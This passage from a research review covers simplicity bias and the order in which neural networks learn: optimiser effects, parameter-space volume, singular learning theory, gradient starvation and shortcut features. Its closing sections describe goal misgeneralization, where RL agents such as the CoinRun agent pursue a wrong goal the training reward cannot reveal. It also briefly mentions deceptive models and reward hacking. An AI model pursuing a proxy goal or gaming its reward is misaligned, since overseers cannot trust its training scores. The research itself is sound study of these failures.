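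A test on small transformers gave a similar result, but it is weaker evidence about large models. The transformers learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The one trained with SGD could also count in steps of −2, but those trained with Muon, Adam or AdamW (a common variant of Adam) could not. The SGD-trained transformer lost this ability when the researchers switched to cross-entropy loss, added layer normalisation or added the usual fully connected layers. Standard language models use all three.

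### Noise from small batches

The spectral calculation uses the exact gradient over the whole dataset. In *From Parallel to Sequential*, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) argue that noise from small batches can bring back the order of learning that Muon otherwise removes.

The argument is easiest to follow for a single pattern, where Muon moves one unit up or down depending on the sign of the measured gradient. Suppose the true gradient is 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The measured gradient has the right sign about 54% of the time, so the average step is 0.54 − 0.46 = 0.08. If the true gradient is 0.4, the sign is right about 66% of the time and the average step is about 0.31. A gradient four times as large therefore gives a step nearly four times as large, although every individual step has the same size. In general, for a gradient g and normally distributed noise with standard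 deviation σ, the average step is

E[sign(g + noise)] = erf(g/(σ√2)) ≈ √(2/π)·g/σ,

where the approximation holds if g is much smaller than σ. The error function erf is almost a straight line near zero and levels off at 1. If the noise is much smaller than both gradients, both average steps are close to 1 and the patterns grow together again. The same noise leaves the average step of SGD unchanged, because SGD doesn't take the sign.

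For a two-layer linear network with strong noise, the average growth of a pattern follows

da/dt = √a·(s − a)

in suitably rescaled time. The corresponding equation for gradient descent has a in place of √a. From a tiny starting value, the pattern of strength 4 is now half learned at t = 0.88 and the pattern of strength 1 at t = 1.76. The strong pattern is ahead again, but the weak one is already 17% learned when the strong one reaches half. With gradient descent and a starting value of 0.000001, it would be less than 0.01% learned. Noise alone therefore restores an order in this model but not separate steps. Depth sharpens the order, because with L layers √a becomes a^(1−1/L), which approaches the two-layer gradient descent equation as L grows.

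Jacobs and Burkholz tested this on a two-layer linear network with five patterns to learn. Muon learned them in parallel when each training step used all 2,000 examples, and one after another when each step used a single example. The stages of learning were more distinct than the equation predicts. Jacobs and Burkholz suggest this is because real batch noise has a structure that their model leaves out.

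Their evidence from larger models concerns the weights after training. They measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions a weight matrix uses, with weak directions counting for less. In an image transformer trained on ImageNet with Muon, smaller batches led to a lower effective rank. For the matrix that determines which image patches attend to each other, effective rank was about 42% higher with the largest batches than with the smallest. In a language model with 162 million parameters, a fourfold increase in batch size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%, or 0.3% when they also increased the learning rate.

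These results fit the theory, but a lower rank at the end of training doesn't show that the model learned its patterns in sequence. The language models were also all trained on the same amount of text, so those with larger batches took fewer steps, which could affect the rank separately from noise. Small batches aren't always enough either, since spectral gradient descent failed to find the shared solution in the task with seven sources even with only 14 examples per batch.

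### Adam compared with SGD

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares Adam and gradient descent on two classes of points in a plane. One class forms a cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the other. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary bends around the left cluster.

They proved that a two-layer ReLU network learns a straight boundary when trained with gradient descent and a bent one when trained with sign descent. The horizontal part of the gradient is usually larger, so under gradient descent every neuron eventually points along the horizontal axis. Sign descent gives the vertical part the same weight, turning an update of (1, 0.1) into (1, 1). The proofs assume unlimited data and a simplified loss. A network trained with ordinary Adam on 5,000 points and a standard loss learned a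 similar bend, but this improved test accuracy by only 0.32 percentage points.

The gap was larger when the training data contained a shortcut. The researchers put a red patch on images of the digit 0 and a green patch on images of 1 and 2, then swapped the colours for testing. A network trained with Adam classified 86% of the test images correctly, compared with 66.6% for SGD. The SGD network's predictions matched those of a linear classifier on 95.5% of the test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network. In another task, with 50 binary inputs, one input predicted the label imperfectly and a more complex rule over eight inputs predicted it perfectly. Test accuracy was 97.9% with Adam and 89.6% with SGD.

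Adam did worse than SGD in the experiment with digits and bright pixels, so it isn't a general remedy for shortcuts. As with Muon, the likely explanation is that giving weaker features more influence helps when the shortcut is the stronger feature but hurts when it is the weaker one. Vasudeva and colleagues caution that a preference for simple features can improve accuracy on data like the training data.

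### SAM and the stability of simple solutions

Sharpness-Aware Minimisation (SAM) takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. It is designed to find flat minima, where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the loss.

*A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (Chang and Khanna, 2025) examines which minima each method can stay near. With full-batch gradient descent, a direction of curvature λ is stable if the learning rate times λ is below 2. In the paper's approximation, SAM replaces λ with λ + cλ², where c grows with the size of the uphill step. If c = 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.15, a curvature of 10 gives a product of 1.5 for gradient descent, which is stable, but 3 for SAM, which is unstable. For a curvature of 1, the product rises only from 0.15 to 0.165.

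With random batches, stability also depends on whether different examples curve the loss in the same directions. They do when the examples share features, but not when the network memorises each example with its own neuron. Chang and Khanna constructed equally flat solutions to one task, varying how many input features the solutions used. Those that used fewer features were more stable under SGD, and SAM widened the difference.

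This mechanism favours simple solutions at the end of training and is not directly relevant to the order in which a network learns. The experimental support is also modest. In small ReLU networks, the number of directions needed to describe most of the variation in the learned features fell from 6.2 with SGD to 5.6 with the strongest SAM setting. The measured overlap between examples fell by about half, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which SAM favours solutions with more overlap.

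### How far results for gradient descent carry over

The broad order of learning in language models probably doesn't depend on plain gradient descent, because these models are usually trained with Adam and researchers still find that they learn word frequencies before longer patterns. The formulas for the length of plateaus are much less likely to hold under Adam or Muon. They depend on growth being slow when the weights are small, and both optimisers largely remove this link between growth and weight size. Batch noise can partly restore the link, but the effect depends on how large the noise is relative to the gradient for each pattern, so knowing the optimiser isn't enough to predict whether a model will learn in steps.

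The difference could affect how much warning a developer gets. In the two-pattern example, the weak pattern under gradient descent reaches 1% of its final strength 58% of the way through the time it takes to reach 90%. Under spectral gradient descent without noise, it reaches 1% about 11% of the way through. A developer who knew what to measure could see the pattern proportionally earlier in its growth with the spectral method. But the weak pattern would no longer be learned after the strong one, so the developer couldn't count on a simpler stage of behaviour coming first.

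## Why simple functions occupy more of parameter space

Training usually ends on one of many functions that fit the data. The order of learning can influence which one, and so can volume, meaning how much of parameter space produces each function. Some functions occupy vastly more of it than others, and if training tends to end in large regions, it will favour those functions. In the networks researchers have measured, the functions that occupy the most space are mostly simple.

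### Drawing networks at random

A single neuron shows why some functions occupy more of parameter space than others. Suppose it receives one bit x and outputs 1 if b + wx is above zero, and 0 otherwise. It can compute four functions: always 0, always 1, copy x and flip x. If w and b are independent draws from the same normal distribution centred on zero, each constant function has probability 3/8, while copying and flipping each have probability 1/8. The constants are more common because b affects the outputs for both values of x, so a large positive or negative b makes them the same. Larger networks also use the same parameters for many inputs, so their outputs for similar inputs tend to match.

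Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis measured the shares for a larger network in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. It had seven input bits, two layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one output bit. There are 2¹²⁸ possible functions of seven bits, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network could express almost all of them. If they were all equally likely, ten billion random draws would almost certainly produce ten billion different functions. Instead, some functions came up again and again. When the researchers ranked the functions from most to least common, the probability of the function at rank r was close to

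P(r) = 1/(r·ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1/(88.7r).

By this formula, the most common function comes up in about 1.1% of draws and the hundredth most common in about 0.011%. The curve hardly changed when the researchers drew the network's parameters from other normal or uniform distributions. They estimate that the probabilities of all the functions span 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion draws can reveal only about eight. The rest is extrapolation, although the formula has no adjustable parameters and fits well over the range they could measure.

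### The probability bound

The common functions were also simple. Valle-Pérez and colleagues explain this with a bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis derived in 2018 for a wide class of input-output maps, including the folding of RNA molecules:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here P(f) is the probability that a random draw produces the function f, and K(f) is its complexity. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. The highest probability a function can have therefore falls exponentially as its complexity rises. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves that maximum.

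The argument comes from data compression, where an efficient code gives short labels to common items. A function that comes up once in 1,000 random draws of the parameters needs a label of about 10 bits. Anyone who has a description of the network can work out the probabilities, build the code and recover the function from its label. The function's shortest description therefore can't be much longer than 10 bits plus the description of the network. A function that needs 100 bits beyond the description of the network can't come up as often as once in 1,000 draws.

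Strictly, K(f) should be the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the function's table of answers. Lempel-Ziv compression served as a stand-in. It splits the string of 128 answers into "words", starting a new word each time it has read a sequence it hasn't seen before. The complexity is the number of words, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards, times log₂ 128 = 7. A string that averages 12 words has a complexity of 84, and a string of identical answers has a complexity of 7 by definition. The result depends partly on the order in which the inputs are listed, which is not a property of the function. But probability also correlated with the length of the shortest logical expression and with measures based on sensitivity.

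The bound rules out functions that are both common and complex, but it allows simple functions to be rare. It also doesn't prove that a network is biased, since a network that produced every function equally often could satisfy it. The evidence for the bias comes from the random draws, which are only practical for small networks. For a four-layer convolutional network, the researchers drew 250 sets of parameters and recorded how each labelled 1,000 CIFAR10 images. They couldn't count repeats, so they estimated the probability of each labelling with a Gaussian process, a mathematical description of very wide random networks. The more probable labellings again tended to be simpler, with simplicity this time measured by the share of images close to a boundary between classes.

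### Why a weaker bias is not enough

A typical random network may not compute a simple function, even if each simple function is far more likely than each complex one. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so there are about a thousand times as many at K = 60 as at K = 50. If the probability of each function falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. Mingard, Rees and colleagues found nearly this balance in a ten-layer network (*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, 2025; preprint 2023).

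Suppose the bias is slightly weaker, and the probability of each function falls as 2^(−0.8K) instead. Each level of complexity then has a total probability proportional to 2^(0.2K), so K = 120 is about a million times as likely as K = 20. Any given simple function is still much more likely than any given complex one, but almost every draw produces a complex function.

Mingard and colleagues could weaken the bias because their network used tanh neurons. When the weights of such a network are large, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and similar inputs can produce unrelated outputs. Physicists call this the chaotic regime. Increasing the standard deviation of the random weights, σ_w, from 1 to 8 weakened the bias, but they estimate that the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. Complex functions outnumber simple ones by so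 much, however, that the network with σ_w = 8 mostly produced complex ones.

They then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, using a version of SGD that picks examples more often if the network has recently got them wrong. With σ_w = 1, the function that training found most often was usually simpler than the target. With σ_w = 8, training usually found functions more complex than the target, and the network made many more errors on new inputs when the target was simple, though the gap narrowed for complex targets. In a similar experiment with 100 training inputs and 10,000 samples, the network with σ_w = 1 never found a solution with a complexity much above 70, and the one with σ_w = 8 never found one much below 70.

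Fully connected networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR10 also made more errors as σ_w increased. This is better evidence than a correlation between simplicity and accuracy, because the researchers deliberately changed the bias. However, σ_w also sets the size of the initial weights, so the experiment changed both the prior and the training path.

### Predicting the result of training

To separate the effects of the network and the data, Mingard and colleagues used Bayes' rule, which says how to update a prior in the light of evidence. They considered only functions that fit all the training examples. For a given training set, the updated probability of such a function is its prior probability divided by the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. Averaged over training sets of m examples, this is approximately

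P(f | data) ∝ P(f)·(1 − ε)ᵐ,

where ε is the share of all inputs on which f gives the wrong answer. The second factor is the chance that a function with error rate ε gets m random examples right. With m = 64, it is about 37% for a function that is wrong on 2 of the 128 inputs, but only 0.02% for one that is wrong on 16. The data thus remove most functions that are far from the target, and the prior determines which of the remaining functions are most likely.

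There are too many functions to apply this formula to each one, so the researchers grouped them by complexity. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the level's total prior probability by the average of (1 − ε)ᵐ for the five most accurate functions they had found at that level. They compared the result with 1,000 training runs that used different initial parameters and training sets. The calculation correctly predicted the main differences between the two networks for three targets and several sizes of training set. It used no information about the path of training, so in this small system the prior and the data account for most of the complexity of the final function.

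For larger networks, Valle-Pérez and colleagues used a theorem that bounds the error on new examples. For a learner that picks functions in proportion to their prior probability among those that fit, the expected error ε satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)]/(m − 1),

where P(U) is the probability that a random network gives the right answer on all m training examples. The more often random networks fit the data, the lower the guaranteed error. With 10,000 training images and two classes, a convolutional network had an error of 2.3% on MNIST and 32.0% on CIFAR10. The corresponding bounds were 13.4% and 48.5%.

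The MNIST bound implies a P(U) of roughly e^(−1,400). The average over all possible labellings of 10,000 images is 2^(−10,000), or about e^(−6,900). Random networks hardly ever produce the real labels, but they produce them far more often than an average labelling. The theorem partly answers the objection that no result connects simplicity to good prediction, because it connects good prediction to prior probability. It applies to ordinary training only if SGD picks functions in roughly the same proportions.

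### Free energy and the amount of data

The volume that matters can also depend on how much data there is. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed over more than two decades, describes this dependence for Bayesian learning. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply it to AI alignment. In Bayesian learning, each setting of the parameters gets a weight equal to its prior probability times exp(−n × loss), where n is the number of training examples and the loss is an average per example. The free energy of a solution is minus the logarithm of the total weight of the settings around it. For large n, it is approximately

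F ≈ nL + λ log n.

L is the loss at the solution, and λ is the local learning coefficient, a measure of the solution's complexity. The solution with the lowest free energy has the most weight.

The coefficient λ measures how quickly the volume around a solution shrinks as data accumulate. With n examples, a parameter setting keeps substantial weight only if its loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. If moving one parameter a distance w from its best value adds w² to the loss, the parameter can move by about 1/√n, which gives λ = 1/2. If the move adds only w⁴, the parameter can move by about 1/n^(1/4), which gives λ = 1/4. With 10,000 examples, these distances are 0.01 and 0.1. A parameter that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. In the model with two parameters and output ab, every pair with ab = 1 fits equally well, so only one direction affects the loss and λ is 1/2 instead of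 1.

More data can shift the preference to a more complex solution because the penalty for errors grows in proportion to n, while the penalty for complexity grows only with log n. For example, a simple solution might have a loss of 0.11 and λ = 10, and a complex one a loss of 0.10 and λ = 50.

| Training examples | Free energy, simple solution | Free energy, complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 179 | 445 |
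| 10,000 | 1,192 | 1,461 |
| 100,000 | 11,115 | 10,576 |

The preference changes quickly at about 43,000 examples. The odds are more than a billion to one in favour of the simple solution at 40,000 examples, and more than a billion to one in favour of the complex one at 45,000. A small increase in the dataset could therefore reverse the preference, even though both free energies change smoothly.

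Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about cases where the complex solution is the behaviour the designers intended and the simple one is a misaligned approximation of it. Even if the training data uniquely favour the intended behaviour, a learner with too few examples may end up with the approximation.

The formula describes Bayesian learning, not SGD, but there is some evidence that SGD's preferred solution changes similarly with more training steps. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Carroll and colleagues in which transformers learned to solve linear regression problems from examples in their input. The transformers first approached a general solution with a lower estimated λ, then moved to one with a higher λ that memorised the training problems. The simpler solution was better in this case, so a low λ doesn't by itself indicate a dangerous shortcut. Researchers can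 estimate λ at successive checkpoints, so it may be useful for monitoring training.

### Whether training follows volume

Volume can predict what SGD will find only if SGD finds functions roughly in proportion to their volume, an assumption that some arguments about deceptive models also rely on. Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested it on functions of seven bits. They trained networks on 118 of the 128 inputs, which leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 functions that fit, and counted how often training found each one. They then used a Gaussian process to estimate how often random parameters that fit the data would produce each function. The two sets of frequencies agreed closely, with some scatter, both for Adam and for the version of SGD that favours difficult examples.

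Plain SGD could not fit all the training examples in this task, so the comparison leaves it out. The agreement was much worse when the Gaussian process assumed smaller weights. Mingard and colleagues call the evidence promising but say the question needs much more work. They cite a 2021 comparison from the same group, by Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis, which found approximate agreement across many datasets and architectures.

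The experiments by Das and colleagues are harder to reconcile with this assumption. Their networks used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network and largely cancels the effect of the weights' overall size. Larger initial weights should therefore hardly change which functions randomly drawn weights produce. Yet test accuracy depended strongly on the initial size when SGD used a low learning rate, so the function SGD finds in this setting must depend on more than volume.

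Extending the runs from 300 to 5,000 epochs left the spread in test accuracy almost unchanged. Das and colleagues argue that how far training erases the influence of a network's initialisation depends on the accumulated effect of batch noise and weight decay, not on the number of epochs. For SGD, they measure accumulated noise as the sum of the squared learning rates over all steps, divided by the batch size. They measure accumulated weight decay as its strength multiplied by the sum of the learning rates.

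| SGD training with batches of 128 | Accumulated effect | Spread in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.001, 300 epochs | 0.0007 (noise) | 26.5 |
| Learning rate 0.001, 5,000 epochs | 0.012 (noise) | About 26 |
| Learning rate 0.01, weight decay 0.001 | 0.94 (weight decay) | 17.4 |
| Learning rate 0.01, weight decay 0.005 | 4.7 (weight decay) | Below 1 |

The model with output ab shows why the final parameters depend on the initial ones when steps are small. With extremely small steps, gradient descent keeps a² − b² constant. If a run starts at a = 1 and b = 6, this difference is −35, and it is still about −35 when ab reaches 1. Weight decay shrinks the difference exponentially, so a and b end up nearly equal wherever they started. Adam also changes the difference much faster than plain SGD with small steps, which fits Adam's much smaller spread.

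The well-tuned SGD that removed the spread used a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images, and reached 94.2% test accuracy. Das and colleagues conclude that the preference for simplicity that matters in practice comes from these influences during training, not from the initial prior. Their evidence does not establish this, because a process that sampled functions by volume would also lose the influence of its starting point. The well-tuned runs are therefore compatible with the volume account. The experiments covered only one family of image networks, on CIFAR10, and do not show how much training removes the influence of the starting point in large language models.

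### Activation functions and tasks that need complexity

The bias also depends on the activation function. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier work that identified ReLU neurons as critical to the bias in typical architectures. But ReLU can't be the only cause, because Mingard and colleagues found a similar prior in tanh networks with small weights. Tanh networks lose much of the bias as the weights grow, while ReLU networks largely keep it.

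Teney and colleagues searched for better activation functions to find out when the bias helps. They built each candidate from a chain of straight segments with about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a new network with the candidate, and an outer loop adjusted the points to improve accuracy on held-out data. They measured a network's complexity by how much its output went up and down along straight lines between pairs of training inputs.

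For image classification, the learned activation functions did little better than ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended on a smooth curve much like GeLU, a common alternative. The learned functions were clearly better when the networks had to predict the class of the same images as a number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven. In this version of the task, the more accurate networks also tended to be more complex, which was not true in ordinary classification. Whether a bias towards simplicity helps therefore depends on the form of the answer as well as on the inputs.

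Tabular data gave a similar result. A small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can abruptly change the correct answer, and a smooth function handles this badly. Across 16 datasets, standard ReLU networks were generally less accurate than decision trees, but learned activation functions closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied by dataset.

Complexity doesn't explain all of these gains. On SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, networks with ReLU and networks with learned activation functions reached different accuracies at the same measured complexity. Changing the activation function therefore affects more than the strength of the simplicity bias, so higher accuracy alone doesn't show that the bias was the problem.

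## When a simple pattern is learned in place of the intended one

A network that learns a simple pattern first may never learn a more complex one that predicts the answer equally well. If the simple pattern already gives the right answer on nearly every training example, little error is left to correct. This is a problem when the simple pattern is a shortcut, which works in training but isn't what the designers wanted the network to learn.

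### How one pattern blocks another

Most classifiers train with cross-entropy loss, which for one example is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. With two classes, the gradient from each example is proportional to 1 − p. This factor is 0.5 when the network gives both classes equal probability, and 0.01 when it gives the correct class a probability of 99%. The gradient from that example is then only a fiftieth as large, whichever pattern the network used to classify it.

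Suppose two patterns both indicate the correct class in every example, one with strength 3 and the other with strength 1. The network adds the support from both patterns to get a total z, and gives the correct class probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which reaches 99% at z ≈ 4.6. In a one-layer network that starts from zero, the support from each pattern grows in proportion to its squared strength. At 99%, the strong pattern therefore supplies about 4.14 and the weak one 0.46, although the weak pattern would have supplied all 4.6 on its own.

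The imbalance is far greater with two layers, because the weights for each pattern then grow exponentially. If the product of the two layers' weights starts at 0.001 for both patterns, the strong pattern supplies about 4.58 and the weak one about 0.012. If the strong pattern later disappears from the input, the two-layer network gives the correct class a probability of 50.3%, which is practically a guess, compared with 61% for the one-layer network.

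Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They described it for patterns that appear in different numbers of examples, so one pattern can keep another from being learned because it is more common rather than simpler.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) develops the theory for very wide networks. When such a network is trained with squared error, the components of its error shrink independently. Cross-entropy links them, because the network's confidence depends on all the patterns at once. For two patterns that overlap slightly in the examples they describe, the paper proves that strengthening the stronger pattern reduces the network's final response to the weaker one.

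An experiment in the same paper used two crescent-shaped classes of points and a network with 500 hidden neurons. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that followed their shape. The researchers then shifted the points just enough to open a narrow straight gap, and the network learned to use only the horizontal position. Longer training, weight decay and the Adam optimizer did not restore the curved boundary, but a penalty on large outputs did, probably because it kept the network from becoming so confident that the examples stopped contributing to the gradient.

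### Scrambling one feature at a time

Shah and colleagues tested how completely a simple feature can displace complex ones. One of their datasets had 50 input features, each of which predicted the class perfectly on its own. A single threshold on one feature separated the classes, while along each of the other 49 the classes alternated in five bands.

To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers replaced a feature's values with those from randomly chosen examples, so that it carried no information about the class, and left the rest of the input alone. Performance fell to chance when they scrambled only the simple feature, but the network's outputs hardly changed when they scrambled all 49 complex features. This happened with fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and even when there were 249 complex features and one simple one.

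The networks could learn the complex features. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature and trained on the same number of examples, accuracy reached 100%.

They found the same behaviour with images that had a handwritten digit in one half and a CIFAR10 photograph in the other. One class combined the digit 0 with cars, and the other combined the digit 1 with trucks. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy without the digits.

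Networks can rely on a simple feature even when it is less reliable than the complex ones. In another dataset, the best rule based on the simple feature was right only 95% of the time, while each complex feature, now with seven bands, was always right. The networks scored 94–95% on test data, and about 50% when the researchers scrambled the simple feature. They scored higher on the training examples, 98.4% to 99.9%, so they had probably memorised many of the examples that the simple feature couldn't classify reliably. Memorising removes the remaining training error without the networks having to use the complex features.

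Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay of SGD did not get the networks to use the complex features. Neither did combining several networks or training on inputs altered to fool the network. But these datasets cleanly separate simple features from complex ones, which real images rarely do, and the choice of optimiser can also shift the balance between features. The experiments show that the preference for simple features can be extreme, but they don't establish how strong it usually is.

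### The simple feature as the end point of training

Gradient starvation concerns the path of training, which leaves open whether longer training would help. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) studies the end point. It builds on an earlier theorem about infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, which says that if training converges, it reaches the classifier with the largest margin for a given size of weights. The margin is the smallest lead, across all examples, that the network gives the correct class.

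Morwani and colleagues studied data in which one input feature separates the classes with a single threshold and every other feature needs a nonlinear boundary. They proved that the final network depends only on the single-threshold feature, however many others there are. The network uses only two distinct neurons, so its effective width is two. More training would not help, because the solution that training approaches does not use the other features.

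The proof requires the features to be independent of one another within each class, and the gap around the threshold to be wide enough compared with the spread of the other features. Shah and colleagues proved a similar result for a more specialised dataset, and theirs holds even when the gap is much narrower.

Morwani and colleagues also tested networks on photographs from Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, and on pictures of waterbirds and landbirds. They looked for a small set of directions in the input that determined the network's output. When they combined the part of one image along these directions with the rest of another image, the output stayed close to that for the first image. A second network, trained on images with these directions removed, still classified them accurately. The loss of usable information is therefore not limited to artificial data, although these networks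 also had just one hidden layer.

### Unequal performance across groups

A preference for simple patterns can also affect some groups of examples more than others. In *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, Bell and Sagun (2022) trained networks on two equally large groups, first on each group separately and then on both together. If the separate networks score 95% and 85%, and a joint network scores 95% and 80%, the gap has grown from 10 points to 15. Bell and Sagun call the ratio of the joint gap to the separate gap, here 1.5, the amplification factor.

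In one test, the easy group consisted of flowers and aquatic mammals, and the hard group of medium-sized mammals and carnivores. The network trained on both groups learned the easy group faster but eventually classified every training image correctly. On new images, the gap between the groups was largest after a few steps and stayed wider than expected from training on each group separately. The researchers also found larger gaps than expected between racial groups when networks estimated age from faces, and between household income groups when networks recognised everyday objects.

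Such gaps can appear even when each group has the same number of examples. Bell and Sagun found that how difficult a group is depends on the model as well as the data. Gradient starvation in its basic form doesn't explain this result, because a model's confidence about a picture of a flower doesn't reduce the gradient from a picture of a carnivore.

### When more data changes the rule

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, by Marty, Kasetty and colleagues, predicts that a network will give up a shortcut once another rule takes fewer bits in total. If a shortcut takes 50 bits to describe and leaves 0.2 bits of error per example, its total for N examples is 50 + 0.2N bits. If the intended rule takes 500 bits to describe and leaves 0.05 bits of error per example, its total is 500 + 0.05N. The two totals are equal at N = 450/0.15 = 3,000, and with more examples, the intended rule has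 the lower total.

With still more data, a third rule may give the shortest total description. It could use elaborate cues that happen to work in this dataset but not elsewhere, taking 2,000 bits to describe and leaving 0.02 bits of error per example. This rule takes 1,500 more bits to describe than the intended one but saves 0.03 bits per example, so its total is shorter beyond 1,500/0.03 = 50,000 examples.

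| Training examples | Shortcut (bits) | Intended rule (bits) | Elaborate cues (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 | 550 | 2,020 |
| 3,000 | 650 | 650 | 2,060 |
| 10,000 | 2,050 | 1,000 | 2,200 |
| 50,000 | 10,050 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 20,050 | 5,500 | 4,000 |

Marty and colleagues tested both changes on coloured handwritten digits. The network had to decide whether each digit was at least 5. In one version, the colour matched the answer in 75% of the images, and the shape matched it in all of them. Networks relied on colour when trained on few images and on shape when trained on more.

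In the other version, 15% of the labels were wrong, so a network that used only shape could reach at most 85% accuracy. Half of the images used one colour code for the label and half used the opposite code, so colour alone did not predict the label. A column of pixels at the edge of each image contained one of 100 patterns, 50 for each code. A network that memorised all the patterns could tell which code applied and read the label from the colour. Networks relied most on shape at intermediate dataset sizes, then switched to the patterns and colour when trained on more data. After switching, they would fail on new images with unfamiliar patterns, so in this case more data made the networks less robust.

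Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed dataset sizes for the switch had a correlation of 0.976. But this agreement partly follows from how complexity was measured. The researchers estimated a rule's description length by training networks on growing datasets in which only one feature was informative, then adding up the extra loss before the network had mastered the rule. A rule therefore counts as simple if this kind of network can learn it from few examples.

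The test still shows that we can predict which of two competing features a network will use from how easily it learns each one separately. Near the dataset size where the switch was predicted, the networks shifted gradually from one feature to the other. But each dataset size required a new network, so the results don't show how one network would change during a single training run. The networks were also all small and fully connected.

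The account also explains why more data may not help. If the shortcut and the intended rule both fit the training data perfectly, the intended rule never encodes the data in fewer bits, so the shortcut gives the shorter total description for any number of examples.

### From shortcuts to goals

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a system that chooses actions, to collect reward. The agent can also take a shortcut by learning a goal that usually leads to the reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that keep their abilities in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal. This differs from reward hacking, in which the agent scores well on the reward as written.

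Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so going right and getting the coin earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

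The success rate can make this kind of failure look like partial success. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent, included to show how often an agent picks up the coin in passing, collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava more successfully. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore also scores agents on the suspected wrong goal. Those scores suggest that the agents kept enough of their abilities to pursue the wrong goal on levels where the two goals differ.

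A single training run can produce two different shortcuts. The CoinRun agent had one part that chose actions and another, the critic, that estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic's estimate was typically highest just before the wall, but the agent ran straight through the wall all 114 times it got there. A developer who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have been wrong.

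### Whether simplicity predicts the goal

Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn such goals because the goals depend on simpler features or provide more frequent feedback. Their experiments don't separate these explanations. For example, in a game that rewarded only opening chests, agents learned to collect keys. Each chest needed a key, and keys were scarce in training. When keys were plentiful, the agents went out of their way to collect them all, even though half were useless. Either explanation could apply, because collecting keys is a simple goal and one that agents can achieve more often than opening chests.

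Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried more systematically to predict which goal an agent learns. They trained agents to reach objects such as a red cross in a maze, with either one goal or two in succession. They then had each agent choose between two objects, using 276 different pairs. The choices were largely consistent. The researchers scored each object using some of an agent's choices, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

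Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour. The values that agents learned for the first goal persisted after training on the second, and if the two goals shared a feature, agents learned to value the new feature less. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which training raises the total value of a goal's features to a fixed target, with more salient features receiving a larger share.

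For example, the target could be 5, with shape taking four times as large a share as colour. Training on a red cross gives "cross" a value of 4 and "red" a value of 1. Training on a blue cross then starts from a total of 4, so it adds only 0.8 to "cross" and 0.2 to "blue". Without the first stage, "blue" would have reached 1. The agent now values a red cross at 5.8 and a blue one at 5, so it would choose the red cross about 69% of the time, although its latest training rewarded only the blue one.

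The full model, fitted only to agents trained in one stage, also predicted the choices of agents trained in two stages. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order had a real but fairly small effect. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with one type of network and one algorithm.

They inferred how salient each feature was from the agents' behaviour, so their results don't establish that simplicity determines the goal. Establishing that would require an independent measure of simplicity that predicts the goal before training. The ranking of features also seems to depend on the setting. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, following colour instead of shape.

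### A failure that training rewards do not show

In CoinRun, the wrong goal earned the same reward as the intended one on every training level, so a developer watching the reward would have seen only an agent getting better at the game. The failure appeared when the coin was moved, but the agent itself had not changed at that moment.

The developer's tests did not detect the failure, but moving the coin in a few test levels at each checkpoint would have revealed it. To design such a test, a developer has to know which correlation to break, and this is much harder to work out for a model that does many kinds of task than for one that plays a game with one coin.

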